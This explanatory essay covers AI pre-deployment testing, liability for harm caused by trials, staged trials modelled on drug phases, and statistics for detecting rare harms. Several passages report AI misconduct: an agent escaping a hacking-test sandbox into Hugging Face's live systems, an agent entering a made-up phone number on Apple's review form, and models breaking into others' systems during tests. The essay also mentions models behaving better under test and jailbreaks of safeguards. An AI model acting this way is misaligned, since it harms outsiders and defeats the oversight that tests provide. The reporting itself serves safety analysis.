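# Testing AI Systems Before Deployment and Responsibility for Harm Caused by the Tests

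## What counts as testing an AI system, and who can be harmed by it?

Testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means running it to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how it affects the people around it. Developers, the organisations that build AI systems, test them in laboratories, in sealed computer environments, on small groups of users and in public places. Governments, universities and specialist firms also test them. Most of this testing puts nobody in danger, but some does, because certain facts about a system can be discovered only when real people use or encounter it. Some of the people at risk never agreed to take part.

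Suppose a clinic tries an AI system to reduce its doctors' work on repeat prescriptions. The system reads a patient's request and medical record, then either renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor. The software company that built the system is its developer, and the clinic, which uses it on other people, is the deployer. Utah has allowed something very similar. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression.

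### The model and the system

The clinic's supplier probably pays a larger firm for access to a general-purpose model and builds its product on that. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture needed to compute with them. They define a system as one or more models, plus an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, plus the configuration that connects the parts. The clinic's system includes the page where patients type their requests, the link to the medical records, and a filter that sends every request for an opioid to a doctor. Removing the filter would increase the risk to patients without changing the model.

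So testing the model alone cannot establish whether the system is safe, and the firm that made the model is not necessarily responsible for a fault in the system. A Chinese court took this view when it convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court found that parts of the system outside the model had drawn out the behaviour, and it held the system's developers at fault. Statutes can distinguish less clearly between models and systems. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "system".

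### Four settings for a test

The cheapest test is a benchmark, which is a list of questions. The clinic's supplier might run the system on a thousand old requests that doctors have already decided and count how often its decisions match theirs. Doctronic, for example, told Fortune (2026) that its system agrees with clinicians 99.2% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would produce 80 disagreements, and the percentage does not show which of them would have hurt anyone or whether the doctor or the software was right.

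Benchmark scores can overstate or understate what an AI system can do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is precise enough for a developer to train on, and that test questions often leak into training data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) gives the same warning about benchmarks on which every model scores 95%. Scores can also be too low when an agent that could do the task is stopped by a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it may call a service.

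A question set can harm hardly anyone, because only staff read the answers. The patients whose old records supplied the questions may not know that their privacy is at stake. When developers want more than a fixed list of questions, they pay people to take part in tests. In red-teaming, people try to make a system break its own rules. In a human uplift trial, researchers measure what people can do with a model's help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names these two methods, along with automated tests, as the main ways to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network.

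Contained tests suit agents, which are AI systems that act on computers by themselves. The tester puts the agent in a sandbox, a sealed computer environment, and watches what it does there. The clinic's supplier could build a copy of the records software, fill it with fictional patients and connect it to a simulated pharmacy. This reveals faults that questioning the agent would not, such as placing a duplicate order or getting around a locked field. If the sandbox stays sealed, only staff are exposed to the test, but sandboxes sometimes fail. In the summer of 2026, a system that used OpenAI's models got into the live infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of the system's hacking ability, according to Tech Policy Press.

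Testers also deliberately let agents act outside a closed test environment. Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent its own virtual machine and told it to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed human help once, which was avoidable. It also entered a made-up phone number on Apple's review form, which could be seen in the logs but would not have shown up in a pass-or-fail score. The test affected outsiders because Apple had to review the app. To avoid burdening Apple's review queue, the researchers stopped their two rehearsals before submission. They also told Apple's security team about the results four weeks before publishing them. In AI Village, another experiment they describe, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

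A beta test is a release to a limited group of real users. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also use the term for red-teaming, to keep their economic model simple, but the two expose different people to risk. In the clinic, a beta test might mean 200 patients who have agreed to let the system handle their renewals. It can show how people behave around the system, which a sandbox test cannot. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that has thousands of panellists do realistic tasks and records whether they use the AI, override its recommendations or go back to their old way of working.

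An application's risk score can differ greatly between scripted tests and realistic use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reported a pilot that tested applications with scripted prompts, red-teaming and "field testing", in which people use an application much as they would in ordinary life. On a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, a meal planner scored 6.30 on the script and 2.80 in the field. An application for discussing television series without giving away the plot scored 2.29 on the script and 4.29 in the field. The meal planner's script was only eight prompts about Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the field score was lower for one application and higher for the other, so no simple rule of thumb would have corrected the scripted results.

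NIST's testers knew that they were testers. The clinic's 200 volunteers know it too, and they are consenting users if someone has told them what could go wrong. But a company can also move some of its existing customers to a new version and watch what happens. Those customers are unknowing users, who did not choose to be part of an experiment when they chose the product.

In a public trial, the system operates among people who are not its users. The standard example is a self-driving car on an ordinary road. Guerreiro and colleagues treat the official pilot programmes for such cars, which confine them to set areas and conditions, as beta tests on a public scale. These trials can reveal rare events and how people react when they have had no instructions. They also put third parties (people who are neither testers nor users) at risk, such as pedestrians and other drivers. Third parties usually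 do not know a trial is happening, so they cannot choose to leave it as a consenting user can.

### Why "before deployment" is a blurred line

Testing can continue after people start using a system, although company policies often refer to testing "before deployment". State regulators describe Utah's pilot as a controlled experiment, according to Medical Economics (2026), and Doctronic charges patients $4 for each renewal, so those patients are both customers and experimental subjects. The pilot runs inside a regulatory sandbox, where officials relax some rules for a limited time and watch for problems. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug before the system may act alone, a Doctronic founder told Fortune, and afterwards the company checks a random 10%. Some developers defend testing products on customers as a general principle. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam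 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the only proper way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn".

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, exempts research, testing and development that take place before someone places a system "on the market" or puts it "into service", but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. Under the definitions on the European Commission's website, a business places a system on the market when it first supplies it to others as part of its trade, even for free. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the supplier's "own use". On that wording, a free beta test may already be a market release, and a developer that uses a finished system in its own offices may have put it into service before any outsider has seen it.

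Internal use matters most for frontier models. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the buyer. But a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. A thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue aims that nobody intended, possibly even during training. The risk of theft remains even if the company withdraws the model from customers, for as long as it keeps the trained parameters.

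METR, which itself evaluates models for developers, calls tests before release probably necessary and wants companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. The argument is strong for a model that can break into computers but very weak for the clinic's renewal software, which harms nobody while it is still on the supplier's machines.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a period of "shadow mode", in which an agent works on real inputs but cannot change anything. This keeps testing separate from use even on live data. In the clinic, the system would read each day's requests and record what it would have done, while doctors continued to make the decisions. Shadow mode cannot show how patients and doctors behave once they rely on the system, which can only be observed when it is in use.

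### When the trial goes wrong

Suppose the clinic does switch the system on. It renews a patient's blood-pressure drug at the old dose, although a blood test the week before showed that the dose should be lower. The patient, who had agreed to take part, faints while driving and hits a cyclist who had never heard of the trial.

To win a claim in negligence, the cyclist has to show that the clinic or the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury by that failure. Economists often explain "reasonable" with a formula from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

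$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a doctor's check costs \$5 per renewal and would remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of a \$1 million injury. The expected loss, $P \times L$, is then \$10, so leaving out the check is careless. If the check cost \$15, leaving it out would be reasonable and the cyclist would get no compensation. Courts rarely make this calculation explicitly. It is also harder to make for a trial of an AI system, because nobody yet knows $P$ and finding it may be the whole reason for the trial.

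Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. It would be liable even if the check would have cost \$15 and no sensible clinic would have paid for it. The cyclist still has to prove that the renewal caused the crash, which may be hard if the patient had also slept badly.

Product liability law covers injuries from defective products. The injured person generally has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless, although American courts judge many claims about a product's design by something close to a negligence standard. These rules were developed for goods that had been sold or supplied. An AI system being tested may be unfinished and not yet for sale, so its developer can argue that the rules do not apply.

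Under no-fault compensation, a fund or an insurer pays anyone who can show that the trial injured them, so the cyclist does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Who pays into the fund affects how careful developers will be.

Economists would call the cyclist's injury an externality, a harm that an activity does to other people. Guerreiro and colleagues distinguish externalities from "internalities", the harm that users do to themselves through bias or bad information. In their model, a household can avoid the internal harm by not buying the product, but not the external harm, which grows in proportion to the total number of users. That is a reason to keep early trials small. Liability is one way to make whoever caused the harm pay for it, but if the developer is judgment-proof, with too little money or insurance to pay what it owes, the cyclist bears the loss even after winning in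 court.

### Preventing, paying and blaming

People tend to confuse three questions about the crash: who had to prevent it, who must pay for it, and who is to blame. The first concerns duties that apply before anything happens. A law might require the supplier to finish a contained test before any patient is involved, or the clinic to keep a doctor in the loop. In SB 53, for instance, the California Legislature says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the risks they can foresee.

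Someone who did nothing wrong may have to pay for harm. Doctronic has taken out a malpractice policy that covers its AI, so an insurer may end up paying for a bad prescription renewal. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law professor Michelle Mello notes that courts have not decided whether the company itself would be liable as a doctor would, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

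Blame depends on what particular people did and knew. The supplier might owe the cyclist money under strict liability even if it passed every required test. Or one of its engineers might be to blame for knowing that the software missed recent blood tests and keeping quiet, even if the firm has no money left to pay compensation. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) objects to blaming the software itself in the OpenAI test, because people had lowered the model's safety limits, designed the sealed environment, and supplied the tool that let the agents reach the internet. People also made such decisions in the clinic's trial, including whether to give the system last week's blood test.

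## What would staged trials of an AI system look like?

In staged testing, a few people try a new product, and someone then decides whether more people should. Drug companies have tested products this way for decades, and people who propose staged trials of AI often borrow from them. The comparison works fairly well for a product with one purpose, such as the clinic's prescription software, but much less well for the general-purpose model inside it.

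### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

In the United States, a company may not give a new drug to people until it has sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal data, manufacturing details and a plan for the study. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the agency's reviewers then have 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on "clinical hold". Holds are rare, but reviewers might impose one because volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or because the company's leaflets would mislead them.

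Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and takes several months. Researchers adjust the dose to learn how much of the drug a body can tolerate and which side effects appear quickly. In Phase 2, they give the drug to as many as several hundred patients who have the disease, for up to two years. This yields more safety data, but the groups are too small to show whether the drug helps. Phase 3 tests whether it does, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. A company needs good data from two large controlled trials before it applies to sell the drug. In Phase 4, after approval, researchers follow several thousand patients.

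After each phase, the company decides whether to carry on, but it has to tell the FDA about serious side effects during the trial. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25–30% from Phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three.

### The same steps for the clinic's software

The table shows how the clinic and its supplier could adapt these phases. The numbers are examples, and a more dangerous product would need stricter ones.

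| Stage | Nearest drug phase | It may begin when | It stops if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Laboratory and animal studies | The supplier has listed the errors that could injure someone | The system approves an old request that doctors refused as dangerous | The supplier's head of safety |
| Contained tests | Laboratory and animal studies | The system has made no dangerous error on the old requests | The agent gets around a locked field or reaches anything outside the sandbox | The head of safety, after reading an outside tester's report |
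| Small supervised use | Phases 1 and 2 | The agent has passed the contained tests, an ethics committee has agreed, 200 patients have consented, and a doctor will check every renewal | A patient suffers a serious injury that the software may have caused, or doctors overrule more than 2% of its decisions | The clinic's medical director |
| Controlled comparison | Phase 3 | Supervised use has ended without a stop, and a published plan names the outcome that researchers will measure | A scheduled review finds clearly more injuries in the AI group | The trial's sponsor, on the advice of an independent safety board |
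| Wide release with monitoring | Phase 4 | The comparison shows that patients do at least as well as under ordinary care | Injury reports pass an agreed rate, or the supplier changes the model without testing it again | A regulator, or the clinic's board where no regulator has authority |

Testers can gradually increase how much an AI system does without a person's approval, much as drug trials increase the dose. In shadow mode, the system's decisions have no effect. Next, a doctor might approve every prescription renewal, and later only a sample, as in Utah's pilot. A daily limit on renewals would also give the staff time to notice a mistake, which faulty software can otherwise repeat across a whole clinic in an afternoon.

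The plan for a drug trial also states who may take part. The clinic could start with drugs for which a wrong renewal would rarely endanger anyone but the patient. The early stages would then have excluded the blood-pressure patient who fainted at the wheel. Limiting the drugs in this way is also one of the few ways a trial plan can protect the cyclist, who can't be asked for consent.

The clinic should write its stopping rules before the trial starts, because once a patient is in hospital, people with money or reputation invested in the product will find reasons why the case does not count. For the same reason, the supplier's head of safety can judge a sandbox test, but once patients are involved, nobody at the supplier should decide whether an injury ends the trial.

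Changes to the product are harder to handle. A drug stays the same molecule throughout its trials, but the supplier of an AI system may replace its model twice in a year. Rerunning the old requests and the sandbox tests might take a night. Repeating the controlled comparison could take months, and by then the supplier may have a newer model.

### The Nairobi trials

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked up to a randomised trial in roughly this order. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors. In February 2024 Penda gave these officers AI Consult, a tool that used a language model to comment on a patient's record when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team then audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful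 advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored it when it was right.

Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal requires the clinician to read the warning before continuing. Staff tried to break the new version before it went live, and they found a fault that testing with medical questions alone would have missed. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the software checked notes that were still being typed, which could set off another alert, and so on.

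Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 patient visits, some to clinicians who had the tool and the rest to clinicians who did not. Independent doctors who reviewed records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. All but one of the 18 authors worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model.

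A team led from the Kenya Medical Research Institute, and including some Penda staff, tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because what a clinician learned from the tool with one patient could affect the treatment of the next.

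Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, who gave written consent but did not know which group they were in. Researchers telephoned the patients after three days and again after 14. A panel of family doctors, who did not know the groups either, judged whether treatment had failed, for instance because a patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial could not distinguish a modest benefit from none. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, and a benefit of that size now looks unlikely. Reviewers of the patient records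 were, however, more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group.

If Penda had stopped after the earlier study, it would have had evidence from tens of thousands of visits for a benefit that patients may hardly feel. This is a good argument for a controlled comparison that measures patients' health as well as the quality of their notes.

An independent safety board reviewed the trial after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending it. The researchers recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not rule out rare harms. Human supervision was also inconsistent. The panel examined 1,000 pieces of advice behind red alerts and rated 42 of them somewhat or clearly unsafe. It judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, the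 great majority of which involved advice it considered sound. A trial that relies on doctors to check an AI system's advice should measure how well they do it.

The sponsor, the health organisation PATH (2025), called the trial "Phase 3", but no drug-style regulator had required the earlier phases. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product was outside its remit, which left oversight to an ethics committee, two county governments and a national research commission. The researchers followed CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting AI trials that doesn't cover when researchers may move from a small trial to a larger one.

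Both Nairobi studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and stronger models were available before either team published, so Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time. A regulator would have to decide whether that result still applied once Penda changed the model.

### Project Glasswing

The AI developer Anthropic staged a very different release in 2026, with a model that it considered too good at hacking to sell to everyone. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview would go to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to find security flaws in their own systems before attackers got similar models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised a public report within 90 days. It also planned to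 test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

Drug companies choose trial volunteers who can bear the risk of a new drug. In Anthropic's trial, the risk was to everyone who depended on flawed software, and the company chose users it trusted not to misuse the system. This was sensible, but a trial among trusted users reveals little about what hostile ones would do.

The restricted release did show how slowly people repair software. On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also searched open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. It had told the maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Even this restricted release created work for people who had not agreed to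 take part.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had a fair reason for secrecy, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and it was still early in the usual 90-day repair period. But outsiders could not check the evidence Anthropic would use to decide the next step.

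On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that it had yet to develop. A week later it released Fable 5, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, described as the first Mythos-class model open to everyone.

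Anthropic later said that government, private and in-house testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. This is real evidence that the safeguards were strong. But Anthropic's posts on Glasswing had never specified what result would be good enough, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had changed its standard before deciding that the safeguards met it.

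Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5. The company could not check customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the cause was a narrow jailbreak that exposed only minor flaws, and it objected to a recall on that basis.

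The government then reopened access in stages. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that approved organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals.

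### The case for a regulator's veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Under such a system, neither the developer nor an official with a sudden worry would decide alone when to move to the next stage. If the law required tests but gave nobody a veto, a developer could launch despite a bad result. The regulator also needs the test results, because without them it would have little basis for its decision.

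The veto also changes how firms behave beforehand. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would otherwise have collected, so the firm does more testing. A drug company also expects to bring another drug to the same regulator in a few years, and a bad reputation could delay that drug. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with fines for technology companies, which rich firms can budget for each year.

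AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, values the FDA for the knowledge it produces as well as for the drugs it blocks. Companies learned how their drugs worked partly because they could not sell them otherwise. They also had to show that the drugs had some benefit, which AI policy tends to neglect in favour of safety. AI Consult, the tool in the Nairobi trial, would probably pass a test only for obvious harm, but clinics also need to know whether it is worth having.

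A regulator could require approval before the point of sale. Under a scheme based partly on aircraft certification, a developer would need permission before training a very large model, and would agree with the regulator on the experiments the model must pass before release. That could cover theft and internal use, which approval at the point of sale would miss. Even while protesting the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

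### Where an AI model differs from a drug

The FDA knows what it is approving because a molecule has a definite structure. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many people can alter an AI model after its developer has finished with it, by training it further or connecting it to new tools. The regulator will never keep up if it treats every alteration as a new product, but if it treats none of them that way, an approval will soon cover systems that nobody has tested. Alterations also make evidence harder to combine. A regulator can add up reports from thousands of patients who took the same pill, but reports about dozens of variants of a model may not describe the same thing.

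For the clinic's software, a regulator could avoid much of this by approving one version of the model together with its instructions, permissions and intended patients. The AI Now Institute likewise thinks that FDA-style rules suit individual applications best. A general-purpose model has no list of intended uses.

Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have established ways to measure the damage. With frontier AI, regulators may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, and there may be dangers no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to financial regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

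Glasswing weakens this objection a little, because hacking ability turned out to be fairly easy to measure. Testers can count the flaws a model finds and check whether its attacks work. But nobody can yet convert those counts into an estimate of how many attacks would succeed or how many people would be hurt, which a regulator would want to weigh against the benefits.

A more basic problem is that an AI system can harm people outside the trial. A small drug trial is safer than a large one mainly because fewer people take the drug. But a single user of a model that is good at hacking could attack millions of people, so a trial with 50 users is not necessarily safer than one with 5,000. The choice of users and the security around the model matter more than the number of users. Stopping the trial may not end the danger either, because someone could steal the model. Carpenter and Ezell observe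 that a model that fails its safety test may be well worth stealing, whereas few people want to steal a failed drug.

Enforcement is another problem. A developer might train a model in secret or in a country with laxer rules, although the largest training runs need so much computing power that the owners of data centres would probably notice. Even the FDA has trouble with enforcement once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator that let companies release products early in return for promises of later research should expect something similar.

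Carpenter and Ezell conclude that in 2024 the conditions for approval regulation of frontier AI might not yet exist, though they do not call it impossible. The FDA's system also took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government remove bad drugs from the market, review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning this gradually is a problem for AI because the worst accidents might be impossible to reverse.

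### What waiting costs, and who can afford it

People go without a good product for as long as it stays in trials. Korom and colleagues estimated that AI Consult would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda alone. At that rate, a three-month delay would mean avoidable errors in about 7,000 visits. If a drug or a medical AI system saves lives, delaying it leads to deaths it would have prevented, and the victims of delay are harder to identify than the victims of a bad product.

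Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long a bad product would otherwise stay in use. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that the clinic's software is harmful, in which case it injures $h$ people a year. Otherwise it prevents $b$ injuries a year. A trial takes $t$ years, and without one it would take $s$ years for anyone to notice the harm and withdraw the software. If the trial reliably detects a harmful product and exposes few people, it prevents more injuries than it costs when

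$$p \times h \times s > (1-p) \times b \times t$$

Say the software has a 10% chance of causing 60 injuries a year and a 90% chance of preventing 20. A three-month trial delays the benefit, which allows $0.9 \times 20 \times 0.25 = 4.5$ injuries on average. If a harmful product would go unnoticed for two years, the trial prevents $0.1 \times 60 \times 2 = 12$ injuries on average, and the clinic should run it. If good monitoring would expose the problem within six months, the trial prevents only 3, and the clinic should release the software and watch closely. Releasing without a trial makes sense only if the clinic can withdraw the software and the injuries stay limited, so it suits prescription renewals better than a model that thieves could copy.

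The estimate of $b$ is also doubtful, because the figure of 29,000 visits came from a study of errors in records, and the later trial found no clear reduction in treatment failures. People who estimate the harm caused by delay often have to assume the benefit that the trial is meant to measure. A trial also doesn't keep the product from everyone. Half of Penda's participating clinicians had the tool throughout.

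Regulators can shorten the wait by accepting an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of requiring evidence of longer survival. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs in some fields this way. For AI Consult, the early sign would have been fewer errors in the notes, which would have suggested a larger benefit than the randomised trial could find.

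Critics also expect approval rules to protect large companies from competition. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now Institute quotes, call AI licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". AI Now Institute supports stronger rules but concedes that regulatory hurdles have reduced competition among drug companies. It also worries that the FDA has to account to those companies for its budget because their fees fund its reviews.

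Defenders of approval can reply that training frontier models is already so expensive that only a few companies can compete, and that a rule with a high threshold would exempt small developers. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may depend on an industry with few firms, since a regulator cannot watch hundreds. A regulator that depends on having few firms to watch would have little reason to welcome new ones.

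The reply is weaker for applications, where FDA-style testing fits best and many developers are small. The clinic's supplier may be unable to pay for a trial like the one in Nairobi, which had a grant from the Gates Foundation. Regulators could reserve full controlled comparisons for systems that act without a doctor's approval, and accept audits and supervised use for software that only advises. Many small firms would then avoid the largest expense, but under this rule AI Consult would not have needed the trial that cast doubt on its benefits.

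## How much does a passed test prove?

If nobody gets hurt in a trial, the product may be safe, or the trial may have been too small for the harm to turn up. Suppose each use of a product has a probability $p$ of injuring someone, and the uses are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next. One use passes without injury with probability $1-p$, two uses with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $N$ uses with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that $N$ uses reveal at least one injury is therefore

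$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Say the clinic's software injures a patient once in every 10,000 renewals, so that $p$ is 0.0001.

| Renewals in the test | Chance of at least one injury | Average number of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |

Even a Phase 3 drug trial with 3,000 patients would probably miss a side effect this rare.

The test with 30,000 renewals would probably expose the fault, but it would injure about three people on average. If the supplier skipped the test and the software went on to handle 100 million renewals, it would injure about 10,000 people. The test is clearly worth running, although the three people it injures may not benefit from it. Stopping the test at the first injury would reduce the average to just under one, if somebody notices the injury at once and recognises the cause.

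### The rule of three

Testers do not know $p$, so they have to reason backwards from the result. After a test with no injuries, they can ask how high the risk could be before such a clean result became implausible. If they count anything with less than a 5% chance as implausible, they need to solve $(1-p)^N = 0.05$. Taking natural logarithms gives $N\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$. The right-hand side is almost exactly $-3$, and for small risks $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

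$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30,000 renewals without an injury, the clinic could say with 95% confidence that the risk was below about one in 10,000. This means that if the risk were any higher, a test this size would produce no injuries less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the software has a 95% chance of being that safe, which would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the test.

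Trials of realistic size set only a loose upper limit on the true rate of harm. If doctors in Utah's pilot found no serious mistake in the first 250 renewals for a category of drug, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as one in 83. The later Nairobi trial found no death or hospital admission linked to its AI tool, but with roughly 4,700 patients in the AI group, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,600.

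*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Waymo's driverless cars have since driven about 275 million miles, but they did much of it while carrying passengers.

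The 275 million miles is a minimum. If the cars killed one person, they would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only set an upper limit on it, testers would need to observe 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

Far fewer test miles are needed when the harm is more common or the standard of proof is lower. Police and other records showed 77 injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches them on that measure. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level the requirement for deaths falls to about 64 million miles. But a car deadlier than a human driver could then pass up to half the time.

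Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe, and that developers need other methods. Developers of the clinic software could count dangerous errors, which are more common than injuries. Suppose one in 50 of these errors leads to an injury. Software that would injure one patient in 10,000 would then make a dangerous error once in 200 renewals, and a test of 600 renewals would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. A doctor could also catch the error before the patient took the drug. However, this method requires already knowing the figure of one in 50. As the Nairobi studies showed, fewer errors in the records may not mean clearly healthier patients.

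### What the formula leaves out

Engineers had worked on this problem long before 2016. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND report ignores two aerospace papers from almost 25 years earlier. In the same mailing-list exchange, Phil Koopman calls the report "dated" because researchers have since found many limits to such a calculation. Several of those limits matter more for AI software than for cars.

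The formula works only if testers can recognise a harm caused by the software. A fatal crash is obvious, but patients on blood-pressure drugs sometimes faint whether a doctor or the software renews the prescription. If that normally happens after one renewal in 1,000, the clinic should expect about 30 faints among 30,000 renewals if the software is harmless, and 33 if it causes one extra faint in every 10,000 renewals. The number could easily vary by five or six through luck alone, so the clinic could not detect the difference. A controlled comparison removes some other sources of confusion, but it would need far more patients to detect a difference this small.

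A trial cannot detect harms that appear after its follow-up ends. Two weeks of follow-up, as in Nairobi, is long enough for a chest infection but would miss kidney damage that a wrong prescription causes over a year. Enrolling more patients would not help, because the researchers would still stop looking after two weeks.

Testers may also fail to record harm to third parties. The clinic makes follow-up calls to its patients but not to the cyclist. If testers hear about only one injury in ten, the $p$ in the formula is one-tenth of the true risk, and the test with 30,000 renewals has a 26% chance of revealing any injury. Official statistics have gaps too. Kalra and Paddock suggest that the true number of road injuries per 100 million miles may be 103, compared with the 77 on record. Even a developer with detailed logs can overlook harm to outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of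 recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into other people's systems during tests, and that it found a fourth only later.

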